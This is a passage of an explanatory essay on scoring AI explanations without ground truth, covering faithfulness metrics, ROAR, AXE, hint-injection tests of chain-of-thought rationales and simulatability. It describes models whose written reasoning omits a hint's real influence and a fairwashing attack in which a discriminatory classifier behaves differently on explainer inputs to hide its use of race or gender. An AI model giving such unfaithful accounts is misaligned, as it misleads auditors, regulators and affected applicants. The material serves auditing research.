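# Assessing AI explanations automatically, and auditing one model with another without human labels

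## Why explanations of a model have no known right answer to check against

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why a model produced a given output. Interest in it grew because the most accurate models, above all neural networks, compute their outputs through millions or billions of numerical operations that nobody can read as a line of reasoning. Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for producing explanations, but they have had much more trouble finding out whether a given explanation is correct. They can compare a model's predictions with what later happened, but they usually have no record of the correct explanation. They therefore look for ways to score explanations automatically, often by using a second model to check them.

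Suppose a bank uses a classifier that takes in an applicant's income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode, and returns "approve" or "reject". It rejects one applicant, and a separate program gives low income as the reason. The classifier is the target model, the model whose behaviour needs explaining, and the program is the explainer. (A target model can be its own explainer, as when a chatbot gives reasons for its answer.) The bank issues thousands of these explanations a week and uses a second model, the auditor, to accept or reject each one. Ideally, the auditor would compare each explanation with the ground truth, meaning the actual reasons for the classifier's decision. If the classifier rejected the applicant because of the postcode, the explanation is false even if the applicant's income is low.

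In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice of the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that, under the official interpretation of the rule, these must be the factors the lender actually considered or scored. One purpose of the notice is to discourage discrimination, since a lender could otherwise cite something innocuous when it had refused credit because of a protected characteristic. Another is to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can correct an error or improve their position. A false reason defeats both purposes, but neither the applicant nor the regulator has a list of the true reasons to check the notice against.

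The bank owns the classifier and can log every number it computes. If the classifier were a short list of if-then rules, that log would explain its decisions. For a neural network, the log is a long series of multiplications and additions, with no line that reads "income was too low". Somebody has to translate the log into reasons, and that translation is itself an explanation that needs checking. As *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) observes, uncovering how the model works is arguably the whole purpose of explanation methods, so checking them against the ground truth would require already having what they are meant to find. Experiments on the model's internals may not single out one answer either, because even correct causal methods may recover many different explanations of the same behaviour, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

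*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) contrasts testing an explanation with testing a prediction. A model f takes an input x and returns a prediction ŷ. A test set supplies the correct label y, and the error is the gap between ŷ and y. An explainer takes x, f and ŷ and returns an explanation ê. Computing its error would require the true explanation e, which is generally unavailable for a neural network. A score computed from an unverifiable explanation is also unverifiable. The paper calls this the Challenge of Unverifiability.

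A further difficulty remains even when the model is simple enough to read. Suppose the bank's whole rule is to reject anyone whose income is below £30,000 or whose postcode is on a certain list. The applicant earns £25,000 and lives in a listed postcode. Low income was enough for a rejection, but the rejection did not depend on it, because an applicant with the same postcode and an income of £40,000 would also have been rejected. Shanklin and colleagues argue that explanations in general have this ambiguity. The features in an explanation can be read as those the output depends on or as those that suffice for it, and a request for an accurate explanation is incomplete until somebody specifies which. In their view, the setting (a credit notice, a medical diagnosis) has to supply the grounds for choosing. An explanation can still be false on both readings, as "too short a time in the current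 job" would be here, because the rule does not use job tenure.

### Three forms of explanation

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for its importance to the output. For the loan, the scores might be 0.6 for income, 0.2 for debt, 0.1 for postcode and 0.1 for years in the job. For a text, the parts are words, and software usually displays the scores as a heat-map over them. Attributions have been the most common kind of explanation. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) covers 50 papers on language processing, 29 of which explained predictions by the importance of features. Another eight fitted a second, simpler model to imitate the target and explained that instead. The survey warns that the imitation may reach its outputs by a completely different mechanism.

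Different explainers often produce conflicting attributions for the same output. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows four explanations of a neural network's diabetes prediction for one patient. The patient's body-mass index counts against the diagnosis under SHAP, a widely used explainer, but in favour of it under Integrated Gradients, another explainer. Either one of them is wrong or they measure different things about the network, and the scores don't show which.

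A rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences, such as "the applicant's income would not cover the repayments". Some systems have a separate component that writes rationales after the decision. Language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought, but this text may not be an accurate record of how they reached the answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that such reasoning has been evaluated by whether the answer is right, which does not test whether the model describes itself accurately. They compare this reasoning with human introspection, in which people can give a coherent account of a judgement without access to the processes that produced it.

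The remaining form of explanation describes the inside of the network. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input, and a feature is a direction or unit in those activations that responds to some pattern. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A researcher collects the passages on which a feature responds most strongly, notes the words that set it off ("Internet", "computer", "networks"), and has a person or a language model summarise what they share, in this case terminology related to computer networks. Newer methods turn an entire activation into a few phrases of English. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is described as the model deciding to soften bad news. Anyone can check against the text whether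 the state responds to those words, but the claim about softening bad news concerns what the state does in the computation, and a reader can't tell whether it is true from how natural it sounds.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For instance, an explainer trained to imitate human-written rationales will produce plausible explanations, but nothing in its training requires them to reflect the target model's reasoning.

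A faithful explanation of a model is also different from a good argument for its answer, a distinction made explicit in a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023). Low income may be an excellent reason to refuse a loan, but it would be an unfaithful explanation of a classifier that refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode.

The danger of a convincing but false explanation is clearest when somebody acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an obviously poor one would put the judge on guard. Somebody can also mislead deliberately by exploiting disagreement among explainers to obtain an explanation in which a protected attribute appears unimportant, even though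 it determined the prediction. Rawal and colleagues, among others, call this fairwashing.

An explanation is useful if it helps its reader with a task, such as predicting what the model will do or catching its mistakes, and it can do this without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that displays heat-maps over text. When the model is right, the map highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, the map highlights random punctuation marks. Users will find the first sort of map more sensible, trust the model more when they see it, and make better decisions as a result, even though every map is unfaithful. The system would do well on what *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) calls appropriate trust, the user's ability to tell correct predictions from erroneous ones and act on the difference.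 That review of fifteen surveys classes appropriate trust as a criterion for the user and fidelity, its word for faithfulness, as a criterion for the explanation.

Different readers also want different explanations. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) gives this as a reason why no common ground truth exists. For example, the engineers of a self-driving car may want a detailed explanation, while its driver may want a short one. This argument holds for usefulness but seems weaker for faithfulness, since a long explanation and a short one can both be accurate.

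Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what the model computed, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for its purpose. This is sensible, but it makes the missing ground truth harder to replace, because a checker now needs a scale and a threshold for sufficient faithfulness. Löfström and colleagues found no such threshold for any criterion in the fifteen surveys they reviewed.

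### Why human ratings do not fill the gap

An obvious remedy is to ask people, but studies with people are slow and expensive. According to a count cited by Rawal and colleagues, one in seven of roughly 300 papers proposing new explainers included a user study, and one in three relied on anecdote alone.

Suppose ratings were free and ten thousand loan officers could grade every explanation the bank produces. The officers know a lot about lending, but they know no more about this classifier than anyone else can see. They would give "low income" high marks, "postcode" lower ones, and "the second address line was empty" close to zero. If the classifier had picked up an accidental pattern in empty address lines, the ratings would rank the three explanations in exactly the wrong order. Adding raters would make the average more stable but no more accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people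 cannot judge faithfulness because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary", so the officers' ratings measure only plausibility.

The same objection applies when annotators mark in advance which parts of an input should matter. Their marks record how a person would solve the task. They are of little use for checking explanations of mistaken predictions, because a competent annotator would not have made the mistake the way the model did. Mistakes are often what people most want explained.

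Using ratings as the standard can also do harm. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) describes a vicious cycle in which researchers call an explanation incorrect simply because it does not match what people expected. Surprising explanations are then discarded, even though some are useful. The bank, for example, would certainly want to know about the empty address line. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes too far in arguing that implausible explanations are the really useful ones, since an explanation can be implausible because it is wrong. The problem is worse with language models, because their training already favours text that people find convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls their explanations of themselves "plausible by default". Most evaluations of those explanations have still tested plausibility.

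### Proxy labels and their circularity

Because evaluators have no ground truth and human ratings measure something else, they use proxy labels instead. A proxy label is a judgment of an explanation, based on something evaluators can measure. For example, the bank could raise the applicant's income to £60,000, run the classifier again, and label the explanation "low income" faithful if the decision changes. Under the two-part rule above, the decision would not change, so the bank would label the explanation unfaithful even though low income alone was enough for a rejection.

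Four methods can produce such scores without human labels. An evaluator can alter the input and check whether the output changes as it should if the explanation were true. A second model can try to predict the target model's behaviour from the explanation. If the explanation describes an internal state, a second model can try to reconstruct that state from the description. A model can also grade the explanation directly. Each method makes its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions about faithfulness can therefore vary across tasks and models.

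Why trust any of these scores? The natural answer is that a good one tracks faithfulness, giving high marks to faithful explanations and low marks to unfaithful ones. But to confirm this, one has to know which explanations are faithful, and that is the very knowledge the score was supposed to replace. The circle is visible in a definition by Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They wanted to know which of several disagreeing metrics to believe, and defined the "diagnosticity" of a metric F as

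D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v).

This is the probability that F ranks explanation u above explanation v, given that u is in fact more faithful. The condition to the right of the bar is ground truth. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) recounts that they estimated this probability by treating randomly generated explanations as unfaithful and non-random ones as faithful. This is a reasonable minimum test, but a metric can pass it and still not help us choose between income and postcode, neither of which is random.

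Temperature once posed the same problem. Testing a thermometer requires knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer. Thermometers filled with different liquids, all set to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. One way out is to choose one instrument and define temperature as whatever it shows. An evaluator could likewise define faithfulness as a high score on a chosen test. That would remove the circularity, but it would not answer the question that the judge or the loan applicant had.

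Shanklin and colleagues' view of faithfulness partly avoids the circularity. Anybody with access to the classifier can run it to check a definite claim, such as that this applicant would have been approved on an income of £60,000. The circularity returns when an evaluator treats the result as establishing why the classifier rejected the applicant, or when the claim is about an internal process that no one can test directly. Šekrst and Geld add that any such check must be able to refute the explanation and must rest on something to which the explainer could not have adapted in training.

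### Reliability and validity

Psychologists measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or anxiety, and their theory of measurement distinguishes a test's reliability from its validity. A test is reliable if it gives the same score when repeated, and valid if the score measures the right thing. Hedström and colleagues apply this distinction to explanations and conclude that reliability can be studied without ground truth, but validity cannot be determined without it.

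Li and colleagues describe two measures of reliability. For test-retest reliability, one scores the same explanations twice and correlates the results. If X is the observed score and T the "true score", the correlation estimates Var(T)/Var(X), the share of the variation in scores that is not random error, and the usual minimum is 0.9. For inter-rater reliability, one compares the scores of different raters. The "true score" is the average score over endless repetitions of the test, which may have nothing to do with faithfulness. An auditor that accepted every explanation mentioning income and rejected all the rest would be perfectly reliable without measuring faithfulness.

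Low reliability rules a score out, because a number that changes from one run to the next cannot be measuring anything stable. But a reliable score is not necessarily valid. The direct way to test validity, called concurrent validity, is to compare a new score with a reference that people already accept. Li and colleagues could do this for readability, where human ratings are the proper reference, but no such reference exists for faithfulness. For faithfulness they tested construct validity instead. Under this test, two measures of faithfulness should correlate with each other, and neither should correlate much with a measure of readability. This can expose a supposed measure of faithfulness that actually gives higher scores to readable prose. It is weaker as positive evidence, because measures can agree for bad reasons. For example, two auditors that learned from the same proxy label will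 tend to agree whether or not the label is any good.

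## Scoring an explanation by altering the input

Suppose a model reads film reviews and returns the probability that the reviewer liked the film. It gives "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a score of 0.80, and an explainer ranks "superb" as the most important word. The simplest automatic test is to delete "superb" and run the model again. The score falls by 0.45, to 0.35, whereas deleting "plot" lowers it by only 0.02. An explanation that highlights "superb" therefore does much better on this test than one that highlights "plot". The test requires running the target model but no human labels.

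DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models, split this idea into two scores. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction on the input x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness, also called necessity, should be high, because removing the words the model relied on should lower its confidence. The sufficiency score should be close to zero, because the highlighted words alone should be enough to reproduce the prediction. If the model outputs a score of 0.76 when given only the word "superb", the sufficiency score is 0.04. A coarser version of either test records only whether the prediction flips.

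The two scores correspond to the two readings of an explanation in the loan example, where the bank rejects anyone with a low income or a listed postcode. For an applicant with both, "low income" passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test, and only the pair "low income and listed postcode" passes both. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, formalise both concepts and argue that either kind of explanation may miss important features. In the loan example, the smallest sufficient explanation of the rejection is income alone, which leaves out the postcode. For an approved applicant, changing income alone reverses the decision, so the smallest necessary explanation can also leave out the postcode.

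For tables of numbers, a common score is the prediction gap on important features, or PGI. Instead of deleting the k highest-ranked features, the evaluator adds random noise to them. Shanklin and colleagues define the score as the average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where s is the model's output and x′ is the noisy input. The evaluator then combines the results for different values of k. For a companion score, PGU, the evaluator adds noise to the unimportant features, and the score should be low. For images, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) describes a deletion test and an insertion test. The deletion test removes pixels from the most to the least important and tracks the model's confidence, which should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order,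 so confidence should rise quickly.

These scores mostly test the order of the features. Infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as a standard metric, also tests the sizes of the attributions:

infidelity = average of (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is the alteration, and I·φ is the change in output that the attributions predict. If the attribution for "superb" is 0.60 and deleting the word lowers the score by 0.45, the squared error is 0.15² = 0.0225. The evaluator averages the squared error over many alterations, and a lower average is better.

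### Why the score can mislead

Deleting words or blanking out part of a picture often produces an input unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the model has lost information it was using, or simply because the input is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the remaining pixels, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

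The choice of replacement value also affects which features appear important. A spreadsheet cell or a pixel has to contain something, so "removing" it means replacing its value. Suppose the bank approves an applicant who earns £35,000 and has no debt, with an approval score of 0.70. If the evaluator uses zero as the replacement, removing income lowers the score to 0.10, while removing debt changes nothing because the debt was already zero. If the evaluator uses the average applicant's values instead, an income of £36,000 raises the score only to 0.71, while a debt of £15,000 lowers it to 0.40. Income is the more important feature under the first choice and debt under the second.

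No replacement value is clearly neutral. For images, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, point out that replacing pixels with zeros can create artefacts the model has never seen, while filling the gap from surrounding pixels may leave some of the removed information in place. Akter et al. add that scores can depend on the order of removal and on how the evaluator divides the image into regions. They therefore treat these scores as complementary evidence about what a model relies on, not as definitive measures of an explanation's quality.

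Finally, features interact. If the review had praised "superb, brilliant acting", deleting either adjective might leave the score at 0.79, while deleting both might lower it to 0.40. Neither word seems to matter when tested alone. In other cases, a relation between words is what matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. Both contain the name "Rodney", and the match between the two mentions supports the prediction, which a separate score for each word cannot show.

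### Retraining the model after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with unfamiliar inputs. An explainer ranks the pixels in every training and test image. The evaluator replaces the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images with replaced pixels, such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. If accuracy still falls steeply, the removed pixels probably contained information that the remaining ones did not.

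Three popular explainers (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) were no better than a random ranking at finding the informative pixels. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which both combine many noisy estimates, did far better. The ordinary version of SmoothGrad was worse than a single estimate, even though it needs more computation.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. To compare 18 explainers on three image collections, Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five networks for each setting, because accuracy varies a little between runs. This required well over a thousand training runs. They used ResNet-50s, which are small by current standards, and doing the same with a large language model would be impractical. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, also note that ROAR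 grades an explainer over a whole dataset and cannot score an individual explanation. A bank could not use it, for example, to check the notice it was about to send to one applicant.

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the bank's classifier relies on postcode, and an evaluator removes the postcode column and retrains. The new classifier may recover much the same information from other columns and be just as accurate. The result would then wrongly suggest that postcode was unimportant to the original classifier. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model is different and that redundant inputs can hide a feature's importance. To address this, they remove features in increasing amounts and look for the point at which accuracy drops, since it should drop once every copy of the information is gone.

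In one demonstration, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell soon after they began removing features, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR, but the original model probably did depend on some of the 12, because all 16 features shared a source of random noise and a linear model can use the uninformative features to cancel that noise out of the informative ones. If so, a faithful explanation would have included those features. ROAR seems to be a better test of which features carry information about the label than of which features a particular model uses.

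ROAR may also be biased. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias connected with the blurriness of the heat-maps in both ROAR and a related metric, ROAD, and advises caution in using them to rank explainers.

### Comparing an explanation with its alternatives

Deleting almost any word from a short review might cause a drop as large as 0.45, so to interpret the number, an evaluator needs to know how other explanations of the same prediction would have scored. Evaluators usually compare the explanation with a random one. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each explanation with matched random ones under several kinds of alteration and tests statistically whether the difference could be due to chance.

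A single random explanation is a noisy standard of comparison, while scoring many takes time. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, suggest using the reversed explanation instead. They keep the same attribution values but reassign them so that the most important feature becomes the least important, the second most important becomes the second least, and so on. For example, the attributions [0.1, −0.1, 9.0, 4.0] become [4.0, 9.0, −0.1, 0.1]. If Ψ is any score of explanation quality, the new score is

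quality gap = Ψ(explanation) − Ψ(reversed explanation)

A result near zero means the order of the features makes little difference or the explanation is about average. A clearly positive result means the explanation is better than most alternatives, and a negative result means it is worse.

To test this, Eiras-Franco and colleagues scored every possible feature ranking on two small datasets, one with ten features (10! = 3,628,800 rankings) and one with nine (362,880 rankings). They used the Pixel-Flipping score, which keeps the highest-ranked features, replaces the rest with zeros, and averages the model's output over every possible number of features kept. On the larger dataset, the quality gap put 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the full score. More than six random explanations per input were needed to match this, whereas the reversed explanation requires only one extra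 calculation. The advantage was greatest among the best explanations, which are the ones people usually want to compare.

The method also made Pixel-Flipping more reliable. On small pictures of clothing, MetaQuantus, a program that tests metrics, rated the score 0.801 with the reversed explanation and 0.579 with a single random one. The method hardly helped with another metric, Faithfulness Correlation, whose results vary so much between runs that the reversed explanation's score is little more informative than a random one's.

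The quality gap only helps to interpret a score that one already has reason to trust. The experiments show that it agrees with Pixel-Flipping, so if Pixel-Flipping scores the wrong explanation highly because blanked-out inputs are strange, the quality gap will usually do so too. Eiras-Franco and colleagues repeated the comparison on models whose training included masked inputs, and the reversed explanation kept its advantage. But this result also shows agreement only with the original score, not with the model's actual reasons.

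Singh and colleagues address a different weakness, that an explanation can score well by highlighting too much. They show two heat-maps for the same picture of a handwritten digit, one tight around the digit and the other covering most of the image. The model classifies the digit correctly from either highlighted region, and the ordinary insertion and deletion tests give the two maps almost identical scores. Their metric, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), gives the tight map 0.617 and the broad one −0.019.

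MSI first uses a threshold to divide the heat-map into relevant and irrelevant pixels, and measures how much more accurate the model is with only the relevant pixels than with only the irrelevant ones. It then raises the threshold gradually, so that fewer pixels count as relevant, and compares the model's average accuracy when those pixels are visible with its average accuracy when they are hidden. These two differences make up a base score, from which MSI subtracts the fraction of the image that the map marks as relevant. In the example, the base scores were 0.864 and 0.868, so the whole difference between the maps came from the fraction subtracted, which was 0.247 for one and 0.887 for the other.

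This is a reasonable way to choose between two maps when the larger one includes pixels that the model ignores. It is less reasonable when the model uses most of the picture, for instance because it recognises a forest from its overall texture. A faithful map would then have to be large, and MSI would penalise it. The penalty favours small maps, which may be a good preference but is separate from faithfulness.

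Scores are also hard to compare across models or datasets, because Singh and colleagues recommend trying several thresholds and keeping the one that gives the highest MSI. They also trained an explainer to do well on an approximation of the metric. It scored 0.582 on the digits, compared with 0.128 for the next-best explainer, but this is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful, because it was trained to score well. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it did better than a standard explainer called Grad-CAM on insertion (0.739 to 0.637) but worse on deletion (0.581 to 0.384, where lower is better). Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the photographs contain several regions that would each be enough for the prediction. If so, an explanation can identify something sufficient without identifying anything necessary, as in the loan applicant's case.

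### Adding a hint to test a written rationale

A rationale does not rank the parts of the input, so an evaluator can test it by adding something to the input instead of deleting the top-ranked parts. Suppose a language model answers A to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when the evaluator adds the sentence "A professor I know thinks the answer is C". If the added sentence is the only difference, and the model reliably gives the same answer when nothing changes, the sentence caused the switch. If the new rationale gives only arguments about the subject matter and does not mention the professor, it omits a reason for the switch.

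The same test works with a single inserted word. An evaluator might add "allegedly" before "superb" in the film review and see whether the prediction changes and whether the new rationale mentions the word. If the prediction changes but the rationale doesn't mention the word, that is fairly strong evidence against the rationale, because the evaluator knows the word was one of the real causes of the answer. *SIFT* (2026) lists injecting decisive cues that the reasoning leaves out as one way to approximate the missing ground truth.

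If the answer stays the same, we can't use the test to judge the rationale. The model may have ignored the professor, in which case it had nothing to mention. It may also have been influenced without changing its answer, for example if its probability of C rose from 0.10 to 0.40. And if it was going to answer C anyway, the evaluator can't tell from the answer whether the hint played any part. Suppose an evaluator tries hints on 200 questions, the answer changes on 60, and the rationale mentions the hint in 21 of those. The disclosure rate is 21 out of 60, or 35%. Counting the other 140 as successes would raise it to 80.5%, and a model that ignored most hints would appear very honest.

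Even a rationale that mentions the hint may be unfaithful. A model might write "the professor suggests C, but the calculation gives the same result" when it did no such calculation. A program that searches for the exact word "allegedly" would also miss a rationale that refers to "doubts about the acting" instead. Finally, the test covers only the reason that the evaluator inserted, so a model could mention every professor's opinion and still leave out another influence on its answer that nobody thought to test.

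Evaluators can also use removal on models that write out their reasoning. They delete some of the steps and check whether the answer changes, on the theory that it should if the model was using them. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested a metric of this type against human labels of whether the reasoning was faithful. The metric scored 0.349, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one faithful and one unfaithful piece of reasoning, it rated the unfaithful one higher about two times in three.

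The average scores show the same reversal. Among cases where the model reached the right answer, faithful reasoning scored 0.230 on average and justifications written after the fact scored 0.405. The paper offers a plausible explanation. A model that has genuinely solved a problem can often work out deleted steps again and reach the same answer, while a justification written to fit an answer may be so closely tied to it that deleting part of the text changes the answer. On this account, the metric measures how tightly the text and the answer are connected, rather than faithfulness. The reversal was clearest when the model's answers were right, with a result of 0.333. When they were wrong, the result was 0.470, which is not significantly different from chance.

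Human labels are a questionable standard here because people cannot see a model's reasons. But the paper found the same reversal when it used hints to establish which reasoning was unfaithful, so annotator error is a less likely explanation. The paper also cites two other evaluations of such metrics. One found results below chance, and in the other, prominent metrics often failed to beat a random baseline. Deleting reasoning steps therefore looks like a poor test of faithfulness, at least on problems the model can solve in more than one way.

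### Scoring an explanation without altered inputs

All these tests except ROAR depend on how the target model responds to altered inputs. Rawal and colleagues argue that this gives some explainers an unfair advantage. LIME, a widely used explainer, adds random noise to an input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. PGI also adds random noise and measures the change in output. Rawal and colleagues show that for scores of this kind, one can define an explainer that maximizes the score, and that LIME, SHAP and plain gradients are each the best possible explainer for some choice of noise and error measure. The test and the explainer then share an assumption, and a good score does not show that the assumption is right.

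They also reject the opposite approach of comparing explanations with a supposed ideal. For a linear model, researchers often treat the model's weights as the ideal explanation of every prediction. Common measures of agreement then check whether an explanation has the right features, in the right order, with the right signs. If a model computes 0.7 times one feature plus 0.3 times another, any explanation that gives both features positive scores and ranks the first one higher gets full marks, whether the scores are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.99 and 0.01. The marks would also stay the same if the model's weights were 0.99 and 0.98, which make the features matter almost equally, or 0.02 and 0.01, which make the first matter twice as much as the second.

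This is a good argument against those particular measures, but it doesn't rule out every comparison with an ideal. A measure could compare the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and the ideal for a linear model could be each weight multiplied by that feature's value, which differs from one input to the next. The more serious limitation is that neural networks don't have a single weight for each feature.

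Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for scoring attributions. Under "local contextualization", the score should not always favour the same explanation for every input. Under "model relativism", it should not always favour the same explanation for every model. "On-manifold evaluation" means that the score should depend only on the model's behaviour on realistic inputs (the "manifold" is the region where real data lie). Their method, AXE, follows all three. In the bank's case, it works like this:

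1. Take one applicant's attribution and pick the n features with the largest scores, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Drop every other column from the bank's data.
3. Find the k applicants who are most similar to this one on the columns that remain.
4. Use the classifier's decisions about those k applicants to predict its decision about this one.
5. Repeat for every applicant, using each one's own attribution, and report the share of predictions that match the classifier's decisions.

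If the classifier decides by income, applicants with similar incomes will have similar decisions, and an explanation that picks out income will score well. If the explanation picks out the second address line instead, the nearest neighbours will be a mix of approvals and rejections. For a classifier with two equally common outputs, a useless explanation scores about 0.5. An evaluator can also repeat the procedure for every value of n and combine the results, so the score reflects the whole ranking.

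An artificial example shows how AXE differs from PGI. A model answers "yes" whenever the first of two features is above zero, and ignores the second. In the input being explained, both features equal 2. Adding a little noise to the first feature leaves it above zero, so PGI is zero for both the correct explanation and the wrong one. PGI starts to favour the correct explanation only when the noise is large, and by then many of the noisy inputs are unrealistic. AXE favoured the correct explanation for every number of neighbours that Rawal and colleagues tried.

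Rawal and colleagues' main test was whether each metric scored true explanations higher than deliberately misleading ones. They produced the misleading explanations with an attack in which a discriminatory model uses a protected attribute, such as race or gender, to make decisions about real people, but switches to an innocuous attribute on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The explainer then identifies the innocuous attribute as the important one. Across ten such cases, built with data on credit, reoffending and crime rates, PGI failed three times, PGU seven times and AXE never. AXE scored the true explanations between 0.955 and 1.000 and the misleading ones between 0.680 and 0.765.

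This shows that an attack on explainers can also fool metrics that alter the input in a similar way. The experiment is a less demanding test of AXE in general, because each model based its decisions on a single attribute, and the evaluator only had to tell that attribute from one or two others that the model ignored on real data. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply the same reasoning to Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that make similar predictions. They argue that a good metric should favour different explanations when two such models reach their predictions differently, and the same explanation when the models differ only on unrealistic inputs. This clarifies why the principles matter to someone choosing between equally accurate models. But the paper's results come from the same ten cases,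 so they add no new experimental support.

AXE also has gaps. It ignores signs, so it can't settle the disagreement over the diabetes patient whose body-mass index counted against the diagnosis under SHAP and in favour of it under Integrated Gradients. AXE gave SHAP's explanation 1.0 and the other 0.8 because SHAP's four most important features were better predictors of the network's output. SHAP's explanation would have scored the same with the opposite sign for body-mass index.

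The bigger problem is that a feature can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose the bank's classifier looks only at postcode, but everyone in the listed postcodes has a low income and nobody else does. "Low income" and "listed postcode" then predict the classifier's decisions equally well, and AXE can give both explanations a perfect score. But a refusal notice that gave low income as the reason would be false. To tell the two explanations apart, the bank would have to run the classifier on a low earner from an unlisted postcode. No such person exists in its data, so the bank would need the kind of unrealistic input that AXE was designed to avoid.

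## Scoring an explanation by how well a second model can predict from it

Rawal and colleagues' AXE predicts a classifier's decisions from the columns an explanation picks out. A language model can do something similar with an explanation written in ordinary sentences. If an explanation captures why a bank rejected one applicant, its reader should be better at predicting what the bank will do with the next one. Researchers call this property simulatability. Early studies used human readers, but many recent ones use a second language model, called the simulator.

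Suppose the bank replaces its classifier with a language model that decides on each application and writes a rationale. The evaluator shows the simulator one application, the decision and the rationale, followed by a second application that differs in a few details. The simulator predicts the decision on the second application, and the evaluator checks the prediction by running the target model on it, so no human labels are needed.

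The evaluator then repeats the exercise without the rationales, because a simulator can predict many decisions unaided. It has read a great deal about lending and can guess that a bank will turn down somebody with large debts and no job. Suppose it predicts 78 out of 100 decisions correctly without the rationales and 84 with them. Then

simulatability gain = 84 − 78 = 6 percentage points

normalised gain = (84 − 78) / (100 − 78) = 6/22 = 27%

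The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the rationales produced. Reporting only the 84% would credit the rationales with predictions the simulator could get right without them. But the normalised figure becomes unstable when the simulator already does well without rationales. If it had started at 98 out of 100, one more correct prediction would have counted as a gain of 50%.

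A gain of 6 in 100 is also weak evidence. The rationales might have corrected ten predictions and made four others wrong, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time even if the rationales made no real difference. A serious study therefore needs thousands of cases.

The new cases must differ from the one the rationale explains, because otherwise a rationale that ends "so I am rejecting this application" would reveal the answer. The new cases must also be fairly similar to the original, or the simulator will need knowledge that no explanation of the original could supply.

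### Predicting a language model's answers

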